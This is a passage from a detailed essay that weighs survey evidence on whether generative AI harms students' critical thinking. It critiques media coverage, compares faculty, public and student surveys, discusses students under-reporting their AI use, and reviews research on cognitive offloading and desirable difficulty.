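The College Fix's *95% of faculty worry students will rely on AI* reported the result as a forecast but left out the warning about the sample. It opens with "ninety-five percent of faculty", which a reader would naturally take to mean 95% of all faculty. The Fox News story includes the word "non-scientific", but it opens with faculty concern that AI "is harming" students' critical thinking, as if the question had been about the present.

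Headlines went further than the survey. Information for Practice's *Over 90% of faculty say GenAI is killing critical thinking* (2026) is a short item on a New York University website that collects news for practitioners. Its text correctly reports that 90% were concerned that AI "will diminish" critical thinking, but its headline switches to the present tense, uses a much stronger verb and slightly inflates the number.

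The Center Square made the largest error in its claim about 9 in 10 students. The same story states that "decreased attention spans from GenAI will be 83%", which treats the share of professors who expect an effect as a measurement of the effect. It describes the professors only as "sampled nationwide", so readers couldn't have known that the sample came from two mailing lists.

Soundar-Shah and Kestigian, who work in education, make a subtler version of the same mistake. They cite the 90% accurately as a forecast, but their next question begins "If a new tool can erode critical thinking this quickly". The survey contains no evidence about whether critical thinking is eroding, or how quickly. Their main argument, that colleges should teach critical thinking explicitly, doesn't depend on this claim.

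### The case for taking the survey seriously

Watson and Rainie can fairly say that they disclosed the limits of their sample where a careful journalist would see them. The warning appears in their report, in the published list of questions and answers, and twice in the press release, first directly under the headline.

The reply deals with the sample better than with the presentation. The headline of the press release and Watson and Rainie's first slide both call the research a "national survey". That is accurate if it means that people from all over the country took part, but many readers will assume the results represent the whole country. The slides never use the word "non-scientific" and refer readers to a website for the methodology. The change from "may" to "will" was also in the press release before any journalist saw it.

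A better defence is that the respondents know what they are talking about. In Watson and Rainie's report, Elon's president, Connie Book, accurately describes them as "on the front lines of teaching and learning", which would not be true of a random sample of the public.

This matters for whether the forecast is right, though it doesn't make the sample more representative. A doctor's opinion about a patient is worth hearing even if that doctor is not typical of the profession. If these professors are good judges of how AI affects their students, their forecast deserves some weight whether the figure for all faculty is 90% or 75%. If they are poor judges, a perfectly random sample of them would only have measured the same mistake more precisely.

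## What other surveys of faculty found

A few months before Watson and Rainie's survey, the College Board asked a larger group a similar question and got almost the same answer. Its survey ran from June to August 2025 and drew 3,482 respondents at American colleges. Angehr, Bloem and colleagues (2026) reported in *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* that 85% agreed that AI tools make students less likely to develop critical thinking abilities. The results on dependence were also close to Watson and Rainie's, with 89% agreeing that AI makes students overly dependent on technology for basic tasks.

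The College Board's statement was about AI's current effects, whereas Watson and Rainie asked about its possible future effects. Its wording, that students are less likely to "develop" critical thinking, is also clearer than Watson and Rainie's "diminish".

Like the January 2026 survey, though, the College Board used a one-sided statement about critical thinking. Respondents could agree or disagree, completely or somewhat, and the 85% combines both levels of agreement. They also rated statements favourable to AI on the same scale, and 55% agreed that AI helps students understand complex concepts through personalised explanations, so at least 40% must have agreed with both statements.

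When the College Board asked for an overall view of AI in higher education, 45% of respondents were negative, 34% positive and 22% neutral. So at least about four in ten thought AI was bad for critical thinking but were not against it overall.

This sample's quality is also uncertain, because Angehr and colleagues don't explain how they recruited people or whether they weighted the answers, and about one in six respondents described themselves as something other than a professor or lecturer. But its mix of subjects was quite different from that of the January 2026 survey, which had far more humanities professors. Natural scientists made up 19% of this sample, and mathematicians and computer scientists 12% each, with some people counted in more than one field. The similar results therefore support the view that the January survey's 90% was not due to its large number of humanities professors.

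### English professors and business professors

Overall attitudes to AI in higher education varied greatly by discipline in the College Board survey. The remaining respondents in each row of this table were neutral.

| Discipline | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 17% |
| History | 58% | 21% |
| Humanities (such as philosophy, religion and law) | 58% | 22% |
| Social sciences | 51% | 29% |
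| Arts and music | 49% | 21% |
| Foreign and classical languages | 48% | 29% |
| Natural sciences | 41% | 36% |
| Mathematics | 34% | 37% |
| Engineering | 30% | 50% |
| Computer sciences | 27% | 54% |
| Health sciences | 26% | 49% |
| Business and communications | 25% | 52% |

The share of English professors with a negative view of AI overall was 41 percentage points higher than the share of business and communications professors. The disciplines differed much less on whether AI harms students. At least 69% of professors in every discipline agreed with each of the College Board's four unfavourable statements, including the one on critical thinking. So at least 44% of business and communications professors must have thought AI was holding back students' critical thinking without having a negative view of it overall.

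Angehr and colleagues think the disciplines differ mainly because some rely on writing that students do at home. In English, 60% of professors reported moderate or significant challenges in managing students' use of AI, compared with 27% in mathematics, where in-person tests are more common. One mathematics professor wrote, "Not a problem for math. Big problem for the humanities." A business professor who had replaced research papers with applied assignments, and encouraged students to use AI on them, wrote, "What I once called cheating I now call intelligent learning."

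If this explanation is right, the overall question partly measures how much trouble AI has caused for a professor's own assignments. That would explain why a business professor and an English professor can give similar answers about students' thinking but very different ones about AI. It would also make the agreement on critical thinking a little more convincing, because many of the professors who agree teach courses that have not suffered much.

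The type of college made less difference than the discipline. At colleges with no admissions criteria, 36% of faculty were negative about AI overall, compared with 51% at the most selective ones. Faculty at both kinds of college gave similar answers to the unfavourable statements about students.

### Professors who use AI and professors who don't

In the College Board survey, 69% of the professors who had never used AI in their work were negative about it overall, and 10% were positive. Those who had used it were almost evenly split, with 38% negative and 40% positive. The two groups differed less on critical thinking. About 83% of users and just over 90% of non-users agreed that AI makes students less likely to develop it.

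Professors may stop worrying once they have tried the tools, but those who already dislike AI are also less likely to try it, and this alone could produce the gap. Discipline could contribute as well. English professors were more negative than business professors and less likely to have used AI (73% against 88%), perhaps because it is less useful for teaching literature than for preparing a marketing case. The College Board surveyed everyone once, so its data can't separate these explanations, as Angehr and colleagues acknowledge.

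The category of "user" was also broad. A third of all respondents had used AI to detect plagiarism or other dishonesty, the second most common use on the list. A professor who had used AI only to run suspicious essays through a detector would count as a user, despite probably not being enthusiastic about AI.

Other professors use AI reluctantly. In April 2026, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which represents faculty, ran a qualitative survey of more than 200 of them. Whitford (2026) reports in *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use, Report Finds* that several respondents used AI to make up for teaching assistants, graders and administrative staff their colleges no longer provided. One science or engineering professor used it for "everything", including grading, saying that professors aren't paid to be administrators as well as teachers. Respondents also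 complained that AI had worsened learning outcomes. The AAUP acknowledges that the sample is too small to represent all its members, so the survey is better evidence of why some professors use AI than of how many hold a given view.

A researcher could test whether using AI changes professors' minds by giving training and access to a random half of a group of non-users, then surveying everyone a year later. The result might matter a lot for overall attitudes, but much less for the critical thinking figure. If every non-user in the College Board survey had answered as the users did, agreement would have fallen only from 85% to about 83%.

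### North America and Asia-Pacific

Location seems to matter more. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) includes answers from 18,114 faculty members in 35 countries. The council is a membership organisation that publishes guidance on AI for universities. It asked faculty which of four statements best described how they felt about AI and the future of teaching.

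| Statement | All regions | Asia-Pacific | US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited: AI can make learning more effective and accessible | 43% | 57% | 26% |
| Overwhelmed and uncertain about how AI will affect teaching and learning | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| AI poses a serious risk to human intellectual development | 35% | 29% | 55% |
| AI is overhyped, and basic ways of teaching will stay largely the same | 13% | 6% | 10% |

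This question set a stricter test for pessimism than Watson and Rainie's. To give the pessimistic answer, respondents had to call the risk to human intellectual development in general "serious" and prefer that statement to three others, one of them clearly optimistic. Still, 55% of North American faculty chose it, which suggests that the pessimism in the January 2026 survey is not just a product of one-sided questions.

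The 29% for Asia-Pacific may leave out some faculty who saw serious risks, because a professor who was both excited and worried could choose only one of the four statements. The council also asked whether students use AI at the expense of developing their own skills, and 73% of faculty worldwide agreed, as did 80% in the US and Canada. The gap between North American faculty and the global figure was therefore 7 points on that question, compared with 20 points on the four-way choice. As with English and business professors, faculty who broadly agree about what students are doing can feel very differently about AI.

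Still, the 26-point gap between the two regions is hard to explain if AI's effect on thinking is obvious to anyone who teaches, since chatbots work in much the same way everywhere. Perhaps their effects depend on how colleges teach and test, and North American colleges are more exposed because they assign more essays. Or professors' answers may reflect the public debate around them as well as what they see in class.

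Greater exposure to AI and fear for their jobs look like weaker explanations for why North American faculty are gloomier. Only 54% of them used AI in their teaching, compared with 82% in Asia-Pacific, and their students also reported using it less. They were also the least worried of any region that AI would threaten their jobs, while Asia-Pacific faculty were the most worried.

The council's sampling could account for part of the gap. The council doesn't say how it recruited respondents, how many came from each region or whether it weighted their answers. If universities passed the questionnaire on to their staff, for example, the results would depend on which universities took part, and those most interested in AI may have been the most willing. Not everyone answered every question either, and only 3,174 people answered the one about whether AI helps them teach better.

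The council's presentation is also careless in places. It states in large type that only 11% of faculty find their institution's AI guidelines practical, while the text beside it says 37%. The lower figure counts only those who strongly agreed and leaves out the 26% who agreed. These problems don't eliminate the regional gap, but they make its exact size unreliable.

Faculty within a region can also disagree in ways that its average doesn't show. The University of British Columbia in Canada surveyed its faculty in February and March 2026, received 491 complete responses and described the faculty as "deeply divided". Some were using AI to ease heavy workloads, and others saw it as a threat to the purpose of higher education.

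### Signs of hardening opinion

Opinion may be getting more negative in the US. In *The Harvard Crimson*'s 2025 poll of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, 42% of respondents thought AI had had a negative effect on their courses. By 2026, nearly two-thirds of the more than 460 professors sampled thought so, Whitford reported. In the newspaper's 2023 survey, 47% expected AI to have a negative impact on higher education and 21% expected a positive one, according to Hamid and Schisgall's *Nearly Half of Surveyed Faculty Pessimistic on AI Impact in Higher Ed*. Because the 2023 question was about AI's future impact on higher education as a whole, its results aren't directly comparable with the later ones and don't show that opinion improved between 2023 and 2025.

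The rise from 2025 to 2026 is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, though a change in who chose to answer could explain some of it. Professors' rules changed less than their opinions. About a quarter banned AI from their classes entirely in 2026, up from 20%, and the share who allowed it without limits fell from 8% to 4%. Some professors who think AI has made their courses worse have presumably decided that they couldn't enforce a ban.

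A negative effect on a course could mean that students are learning less, that the professor has had to rewrite assignments, or that marking now involves checking whether students wrote their own essays. Nearly nine in ten of the Harvard professors had received work that they knew or believed AI had produced.

The Digital Education Council found a similar drop in enthusiasm in the US and Canada, where the share of faculty who expected to use AI in their future teaching fell from 76% in 2025 to 67% in 2026, even though the share already using it rose from 51% to 54%. In the other regions, the share expecting to use it hardly changed.

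Trust was the main AI issue in a poll that Inside Higher Ed, a news site, and Hanover Research ran in September and October 2026. Whitford (2026), in *Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics*, reported that professors said AI had damaged trust and eroded their confidence that students' work was authentic. Professors could say this without believing that students think less well. However, a professor who can't tell who wrote an essay has lost one way to judge the student's thinking, and might then assume it is poor.

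Inside Higher Ed and Hanover emailed 100,296 faculty members and received 1,665 full or partial responses, a response rate of about 1.7%. Their stated margin of error, 2.4 percentage points, does not account for nonresponse bias. But much of the poll was about politics and self-censorship, so people probably did not take part mainly because of strong feelings about AI.

One large survey doesn't fit the pattern. *Results from the 2026 Faculty in the South Survey* (Boedy, 2026) summarizes answers from 2,763 people in 13 southern states and describes "optimism about AI" alongside growing fears about political interference. State branches of the AAUP ran the survey, and the national AAUP's report on AI three months later was much gloomier. The survey makes it harder to claim that American faculty as a whole are turning against AI. It doesn't contradict the College Board's 85%, since many of the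 College Board's respondents were positive about AI in general while agreeing that it was bad for critical thinking.

### What the public expects

The best-worded question on the subject was put to the general public, not faculty. In July 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked American adults how AI would change 12 human capacities over the next ten years. They could answer that they expected more positive change, more negative change, an about equal mix, or little or no change. For people's capacity and willingness to think deeply about complex concepts, 53% expected more negative change and 14% more positive. Another 16% expected an equal mix, 5% expected little or no change, and 12% didn't know.

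The sample was also better. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,005 people from a panel that its *public views on being human in 2035* describes as probability-based. A margin of error makes sense for a sample like this, and would be at least 3 points either way. So probably about half of American adults expected AI to make people worse at deep thinking, and pessimists outnumbered optimists by nearly four to one.

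Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises the 53% to 60%, close to the 62% of faculty in the January 2026 survey who expected worse learning outcomes on balance. The subjects differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that if faculty were asked a balanced question about critical thinking, a clear majority, though less than 90%, might well be pessimistic. Respondents also distinguished between capacities. Only 38%, for instance, expected AI to do more harm than good to people's curiosity and capacity to learn.

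Elon polled the public again in May 2026, surveying 1,505 adults. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 55% were not confident that people would retain their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. *Survey* (Sanchez, 2026), a news item about the poll, reported that 55% "worried" about this ability. That wording is slightly stronger, because someone can lack confidence in an outcome without worrying about it much.

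Many members of the public worried about their own use of AI as well as other people's. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of chatbot users felt they were becoming overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt lazy or thought they were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time. Yet Sanchez noted that 88% of regular users said they learned something new from AI at least some of the time. Feeling dependent is weak evidence of lost ability, but it does show that the worry isn't confined to professors.

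### The teachers of 2012

Teachers have largely agreed about the effects of a new technology before. In 2012, when Rainie directed Pew's internet research, Purcell, Rainie and colleagues published *How Teens Do Research in the Digital World*, a survey of 2,462 American middle and high school teachers done in partnership with the College Board. Of these teachers, 87% agreed that digital technologies were creating an easily distracted generation with short attention spans, and 64% agreed that they did more to distract students than to help them academically.

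When asked about students' research, which was closer to their daily work, 77 percent of the same teachers thought the internet and search tools had had a mostly positive effect. The sample was unrepresentative, since it consisted of teachers of Advanced Placement courses (college-level classes taught in high schools) and teachers from a national writing network.

Later evidence on attention is mixed. Ra, Cho and colleagues (2018, *JAMA*) followed about 2,600 Los Angeles teenagers who had no significant symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at the start. Over the next two years, each additional kind of digital media that a teenager used many times a day was associated with about 10% higher odds of developing symptoms. The link was modest, and it may run partly the other way, because teenagers who are already becoming restless may use their phones more often.

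Test scores don't show a general collapse in attention. In *Is There a Flynn Effect for Attention?* (2024), Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig combined results from more than 21,000 people in 32 countries who took a standard concentration test between 1990 and 2021. Adults' scores improved over the period. Children's overall scores didn't change much, but children worked faster and made more mistakes, a pattern that a teacher might well describe as being easily distracted.

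A concentration test measures how well people can pay attention, but the teachers were probably thinking about whether students habitually do. They may have been right about the habit even if the ability held up, though habits are much harder to compare across decades. Twelve years after 87% of the teachers agreed, researchers had found some support for the worry but no sign of damage as large as the phrase "distracted generation" suggests.

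## What students say about AI and their own thinking

Students know things about their use of AI that professors can only guess at, such as whether they read an article before asking for a summary of it. They are less able to judge how AI has affected their thinking because, like the faculty, they can't know how it would have developed without ChatGPT.

### Own use and other people's use

One of the newest and most detailed student surveys comes from Dartmouth College, a selective university in New Hampshire. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, 332 incoming first-year students and a national sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges. The questions, answered between June and September 2026, covered students' own use of AI and their peers' use.

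The table gives the national results as reported by Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*.

| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Creating outlines for papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% |
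| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, not the students, classified the uses as potentially helpful or potentially harmful. They counted explanations and outlines as potentially helpful and the other four uses as potentially harmful. Others might classify some uses differently. In the January 2026 survey, 52% of the faculty considered it cheating to write a paper from an AI outline. A student can also use a summary either to replace a reading or to decide which of ten articles to read properly.

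Most students say they use AI to understand things, and few say they use it to avoid thinking altogether. But about half say they know peers who hand in AI text almost unchanged. Students' reports about themselves and their peers differ even more at Dartmouth, where 17% of undergraduates said they drafted essays with AI and 63% said their peers did, according to a news story from Dartmouth (2026).

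Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon report that 92% of Dartmouth students agree that AI harms writing, though they write only "students" in their abstract. In the survey's national sample the figure was 84%, according to the survey page published by Dartmouth (2026). The claim is worded more cautiously on that page, as the view that using AI for writing "can hurt" the development of writing skills. A student could agree with that without having noticed any harm. The statement is also about writing, which overlaps with critical thinking but isn't the same. A student may fear losing a prose style and still feel able to spot a bad argument.

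Students saw benefits too. In the national sample, 52% said that working back and forth with AI produced better results than either they or the AI would alone. At Dartmouth, 70% of science students said AI deepened their understanding, compared with 48% in arts and humanities, the same split as among professors. Science students were also more likely to say that AI made them more confident in their reasoning (57% against 40%), though greater confidence is only a good sign if their reasoning has improved.

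About a quarter of Dartmouth's undergraduates took part, for a $20 gift card, and international students' share of the sample was twice their share of the student body. The national sample came from a panel run by College Pulse, a polling company, and its results are weighted. But only 4% of the students in it studied arts and humanities, so the national figure for drafting essays may be a poor guide to what English majors do.

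### Are students hiding their own misuse?

Students who paste a chatbot's answers into assignments have an obvious reason not to admit it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, even in anonymous surveys. But this bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. If half of all students pasted in AI text and only 8% admitted it, about five in six of those who did it would have denied it.

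One way to measure this kind of concealment is a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without anyone knowing that they have. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran one with undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. They gave 457 students four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark in some subject, and asked only how many were true of them. Another 467 students saw the same four statements plus one about having cheated with ChatGPT. Because chance decided who saw which list, any difference between the average counts should come from the extra statement:

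share who had cheated = 2.058 − 1.821 = 0.237, or 23.7%

When Nguyen and Goto directly asked the students with the shorter list whether they had cheated with ChatGPT, only 9.6% said yes. So roughly six in ten of those who had cheated apparently denied it. Students were much more open about their plans. About 22% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, whichever way the researchers asked.

If American students hid their misuse at the same rate, about 20% would be pasting in AI text, rather than the 8% who admit to it, which is still far below 50%. The comparison is rough, because the Vietnamese students faced possible expulsion for repeated cheating and answered only six months after ChatGPT came out. The 23.7% figure also has a margin of error of about 13 points.

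Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues also used indirect questions in a much larger survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024. They estimated that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. In an interview with Kapoor, a writer at Berkeley, Chirikov called the numbers conservative and said the survey felt like it was "from a past life already", given how fast AI had changed. Indirect questions make it easier for students to be honest, but students still have to recognise that they broke the rules, which vary from course to course.

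In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas argue that students under-report their AI use. Of the 338 University of Chicago undergraduates they surveyed, 60% said they used AI, but 90% said the average student did, going by how The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes the question. The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Many pointed to shame, saying that admitting to AI use was like admitting they were lazy or couldn't do the work.

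An article from the University of Chicago says this second survey helped "confirm that social desirability bias explains the discrepancy". That is too strong, because the 98 students were offering theories about other people's answers, and some of them thought that students were overestimating their peers' AI use. The gap might also exist without any bias. If 60% of students use AI, then everyone who said the average student uses it was right.

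In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a small pilot study, more than a quarter of students admitted in an anonymous survey to cheating with AI-generated code. The researchers concluded that students aren't shy about admitting it. But only one of the 15 students given the chance to be interviewed agreed, so students' willingness to admit cheating may depend on who will hear it. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of how students use AI in academic writing, similarly notes that self-reports partly reflect whether students feel able to disclose what they do. If a college starts punishing AI use more harshly, reported use could therefore fall while actual use stays the same.

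### Or exaggerating everyone else's?

The other explanation is that students overestimate how much their peers misuse AI. They see ChatGPT open on laptops in the library and hear people joke about it, but they don't notice the student doing a problem set by hand. The Hechinger Report compares this to drinking. Students often overestimate how heavily their peers drink, and those who think everyone drinks heavily are more likely to do so themselves.

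Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon raise a further possibility, that students report the worst thing they have seen among many peers instead of what is typical. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 8% of students paste in AI text and that each student knows eight others well enough to know what they do. The chance that at least one of the eight does it is:

1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.49, or 49%

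That is almost exactly the share who said their peers did it. Nobody in this example lies or exaggerates, and the gap still appears.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon can't rule this out, but they note that students' answers about themselves and their peers match well on some other questions. The same arithmetic supports their doubts. If 61% of students use AI to explain difficult concepts, practically everyone with eight friends would know someone who does, yet only 58% said their peers did. So students can't have answered every peer question according to whether they knew someone who did it, although they may be more likely to remember a friend who cheated than one who asked AI to explain a concept.

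All three explanations are probably partly right. Evidence from indirect questions suggests that the true rate of outright copying was closer to what students say about themselves than to what they say about others. But that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the tools have become far better since.

The plausibility of the faculty's forecast depends partly on how much of the gap is real. A large decline in critical thinking is easy to imagine if half of students regularly skip the reasoning in their assignments. If one in ten does, most of the decline would have to come from milder uses of AI, such as summaries and outlines.

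In the national sample, 39% of students felt they had to use AI because their peers did, and 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair. To relieve the pressure, Dartmouth's survey page suggests that colleges share what students report about their own use. Some colleges did the same with drinking, by publicising that most students drink in moderation. This is good advice if students are exaggerating how much their peers use AI. If they are hiding their own misuse, the college would publish a number that is too low, and students who know better might trust the college less.

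### Do students think AI harms critical thinking?

RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,214 students aged 12 to 29, from middle school through college, in December 2025. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports that 67% of them agreed that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Among college students the figure was 70%, according to Education Week (2026). In the College Board's survey, 85% of faculty agreed with a similar statement.

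Many of the college students surveyed must have had other people's thinking in mind, although Education Week describes them as worried about "their critical thinking skills". According to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, an article from California's association of school boards, 78% of the students who did not use AI agreed that it harms critical thinking, even though it can hardly have harmed their own. Among students who did use it, 60% agreed. Among college faculty, too, users were somewhat less worried than non-users.

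*Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) reports that agreement had risen from 54% in February 2025, while the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May to 62% in December. Users worry less than non-users, so the increase in users should by itself have lowered agreement by two or three points. Agreement rose by 13 points instead, so many students must have changed their minds about AI, probably including some who were using it more.

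Students who believe AI harms their critical thinking may have noticed a change in themselves, but they may also have heard about it from their teachers or read one of the many news stories on the subject that appeared in 2025. Schwartz told Education Week that believing AI harms your critical thinking "isn't proof that it's harming your critical thinking", but added that a handful of studies did show AI working like a crutch.

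The Digital Education Council's 2026 survey, which also covered 27,284 students, found similar levels of worry. Worldwide, 66% of students agreed that AI "could make learning too shallow and discourage critical thinking and creativity", about 10% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The statement combines three worries, so a student worried only about creativity might well have agreed with it. In the US and Canada, 81% agreed, and students there were also the least likely to use AI for learning (65%, compared with 88% worldwide).

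The Digital Education Council also asked students who used AI what changes they had noticed in how they learned or worked. They could choose more than one answer.

| Change noticed | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Less time on repetitive tasks, more on thinking through ideas | 61% |
| Attempting more challenging work | 31% |
| Finding it harder to work through problems without AI | 21% |
| Depending on AI to produce better work | 20% |
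| Retaining less because of relying on AI | 19% |
| No real change | 15% |

Two-thirds of students worried about what AI could do to learning, but only about a fifth of users reported any one of three signs of dependence in themselves. At least 40% of users reported none of the three, since the shares add up to only 60%. Students seem to see AI's effect on thinking, like its misuse, as mainly a problem for other people.

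Some may be right about that, but students can't easily notice this kind of memory loss. A student who used AI to get through a statistics course doesn't know how much statistics they would have remembered otherwise, and may not find out until a later course requires it. The most popular answer, that AI has freed up time for thinking through ideas, has a similar weakness. A student can sincerely feel this is true even if they spent the time sleeping or working on another assignment.

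In the US and Canada, 55% of students said they would not be disappointed if their institution prohibited AI. The council presents this as support for a ban, but a student who wouldn't miss AI doesn't necessarily want to stop others from using it. When the council asked students worldwide which AI skills they still wanted to develop, the most common choice, at 51%, was critically evaluating and fact-checking AI output.

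### Shortcuts and guidance from professors

Survey results differ on whether students mainly use AI to learn or to save effort. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,000 American college students and distinguished "executive help", getting a fast solution with minimal effort, from "instrumental help", using AI to clarify concepts and build skills. Most students used AI for executive help, according to a USC news release, *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (McQuiston, 2025).

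By contrast, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that students at a selective American college used AI mostly to support their learning, for example by asking for explanations and feedback, and less often to automate tasks such as writing essays. The Dartmouth results look more like these findings.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers classify the same behaviour. A student stuck on a chemistry problem who asks ChatGPT how to solve it wants a quick answer, but might also read the explanation and understand it. Whether that counts as tutoring or delegating depends on what the student does next, which a questionnaire can easily miss. The type of college could matter too, if students at selective colleges are keener to learn or more careful about what they admit to.

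The USC researchers also found that students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it in ways that support learning. The news release goes further, saying that most students use AI as a shortcut "unless professors actively guide them". The survey can't establish that guidance causes the difference, because professors who encourage thoughtful use may also set assignments that are harder to hand over to a chatbot, and students who already use AI to learn may be more likely to remember the encouragement. To test whether guidance changes how students use AI, researchers would have to give it to some classes and not others, preferably at random.

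Guidance on AI may help, but most students aren't getting much of it. In the Dartmouth survey's national sample, 79% said they had mostly developed their AI skills on their own. Only 29% of students surveyed by the Digital Education Council thought their instructors were well equipped to guide them on AI, and in the US and Canada the figure was 17%.

### Questionnaires that link AI use to critical thinking

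Some researchers have looked for a statistical link between AI use and critical thinking instead of asking people for their opinion. The best-known example is Michael Gerlich's 2025 article *AI Tools in Society*, which reported a correlation of −0.68 between AI tool use and critical thinking scores among 666 people in the UK. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who are higher on one measure tend to be lower on the other. Squaring −0.68 gives 0.46, so differences in AI use could account statistically for about 46% of the variation in critical thinking scores.

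That would be a very large effect if AI caused it. Few things researchers measure about people predict their thinking so well, even things that have influenced them for decades. The figure probably partly reflects the method, which relied largely on people's descriptions of their own habits. People who are proud of thinking independently will tend to report that they often question sources and rarely rely on AI, whatever they do in practice. Age could also contribute, because the younger people in the study used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking. Some of that difference in scores might have existed before ChatGPT.

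In another 2025 study, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information). The workers described 936 real tasks they had used generative AI for, and said whether and how they had thought critically about each. They reported thinking less critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically when they had more confidence in themselves.

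This link concerns effort on particular tasks and doesn't show that anyone's ability has declined. Checking less may sometimes be sensible, for instance when asking AI to reformat a table. Most of the workers had also learned their jobs before they had AI, so the results may not apply to students who are still learning.

In both studies, cause and effect could be reversed. People who dislike effortful thinking have more reason to hand it to a chatbot, and they would score lower on critical thinking even if chatbots had no effect on them. A larger sample doesn't remove this problem. Chirikov's survey of 95,000 students found that 26% of daily AI users had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that nobody knows whether frequent use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

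Self-ratings are a particular problem when the subject is critical thinking, because it takes some critical thinking to notice that one's own thinking is poor. In the Digital Education Council's survey, 45% of students said that they at least systematically evaluated AI output for qualities such as accuracy and bias. A student who rarely checks a chatbot's answers will catch few of its mistakes, and might conclude that the checking is going well. Chirikov recommends that students ask themselves, "Could I explain this without the tool?" Students who try to will learn more about their own understanding than they would by rating it from 1 to 5.

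## How using AI could weaken or strengthen thinking

Surveys show what people believe about AI, not how a chatbot would make anyone think better or worse. Psychologists studying memory and practice worked out much of a possible explanation before ChatGPT existed.

The argument that using AI weakens students' thinking rests on four linked claims: effort builds memory and skill, handing work to AI removes that effort, fluent answers make students overestimate what they know, and students who practice less become more likely to hand the next task to AI. The evidence is better for the first two claims than for the last two.

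### Effort builds memory and skill

A "desirable difficulty" slows learners down during practice but helps them remember more later. Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, describe an experiment in which people learned formulas for the volumes of solids. Some practised one kind of solid at a time, and others practised them mixed together. A week later, the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the other group 20%.

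Bjork and Bjork explain such results by separating how easily something comes to mind now from how firmly it is connected to everything else a person knows. Easy practice quickly improves recall in the moment but often does little to strengthen those connections. They also describe the generation effect, in which people remember an answer better if they produce it than if they are shown it. When you look up something you could have worked out, they write, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". With a chatbot, a student can look up an argument or an essay plan as easily as a date.

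In *The ICAP Framework*, Chi and Wylie (2014) sort learning activities into four modes by what the student visibly does. They expect learning to increase from passive to active to constructive to interactive. The last column of the table below extends their scheme to chatbots.

| Mode | Example with a text | Comparable use of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Reading silently | Reading its summary |
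| Active | Underlining sentences | Copying the main points into notes |
| Constructive | Taking notes in one's own words | Writing an explanation, then asking what is wrong with it |
| Interactive | Asking and answering questions with a partner | Arguing over many turns, with both sides adding ideas |

Under this scheme, a student who submits a chatbot's essay unread doesn't reach even the passive level. In a materials science experiment from Chi's laboratory, learning rose by about 8 to 10% with each step up. The comparison was imperfect because the two higher groups interpreted a graph while the two lower ones read a passage.

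Most of this research measured memory or the ability to solve problems of a kind people had practised. Applying it to critical thinking assumes that judging evidence also improves with practice and suffers without it. That seems likely, but these experiments didn't test it.

### Offloading removes the effort

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviews research on what leads people to hand over mental work and how doing so affects their thinking. According to *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026), research in this field has found that people remember objects less well after photographing them.

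Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, show the trade-off in more detail. They asked 172 students to copy arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. The students could memorise several pictures per look or keep looking back. Half had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. These students looked back less and did worse at the copying, but remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test.

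In a second experiment, offloading still harmed memory when students knew that a test was coming. But in a third, people who were made to offload as much as possible and told about the test almost completely avoided this harm. Offloading frees up some attention, and people who want to learn can apparently use it to learn. A student who expects an exam without AI has a similar reason to do so, though the exam may be months away when an essay is due the next day.

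Chatbots also make it unusually tempting to offload mental work. According to the review *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, people offload more when a tool responds quickly and takes few steps to use. If a two-second wait can change how much students memorise, a tool that drafts an essay in under a minute could plausibly change much more.

### Overconfidence and the next task

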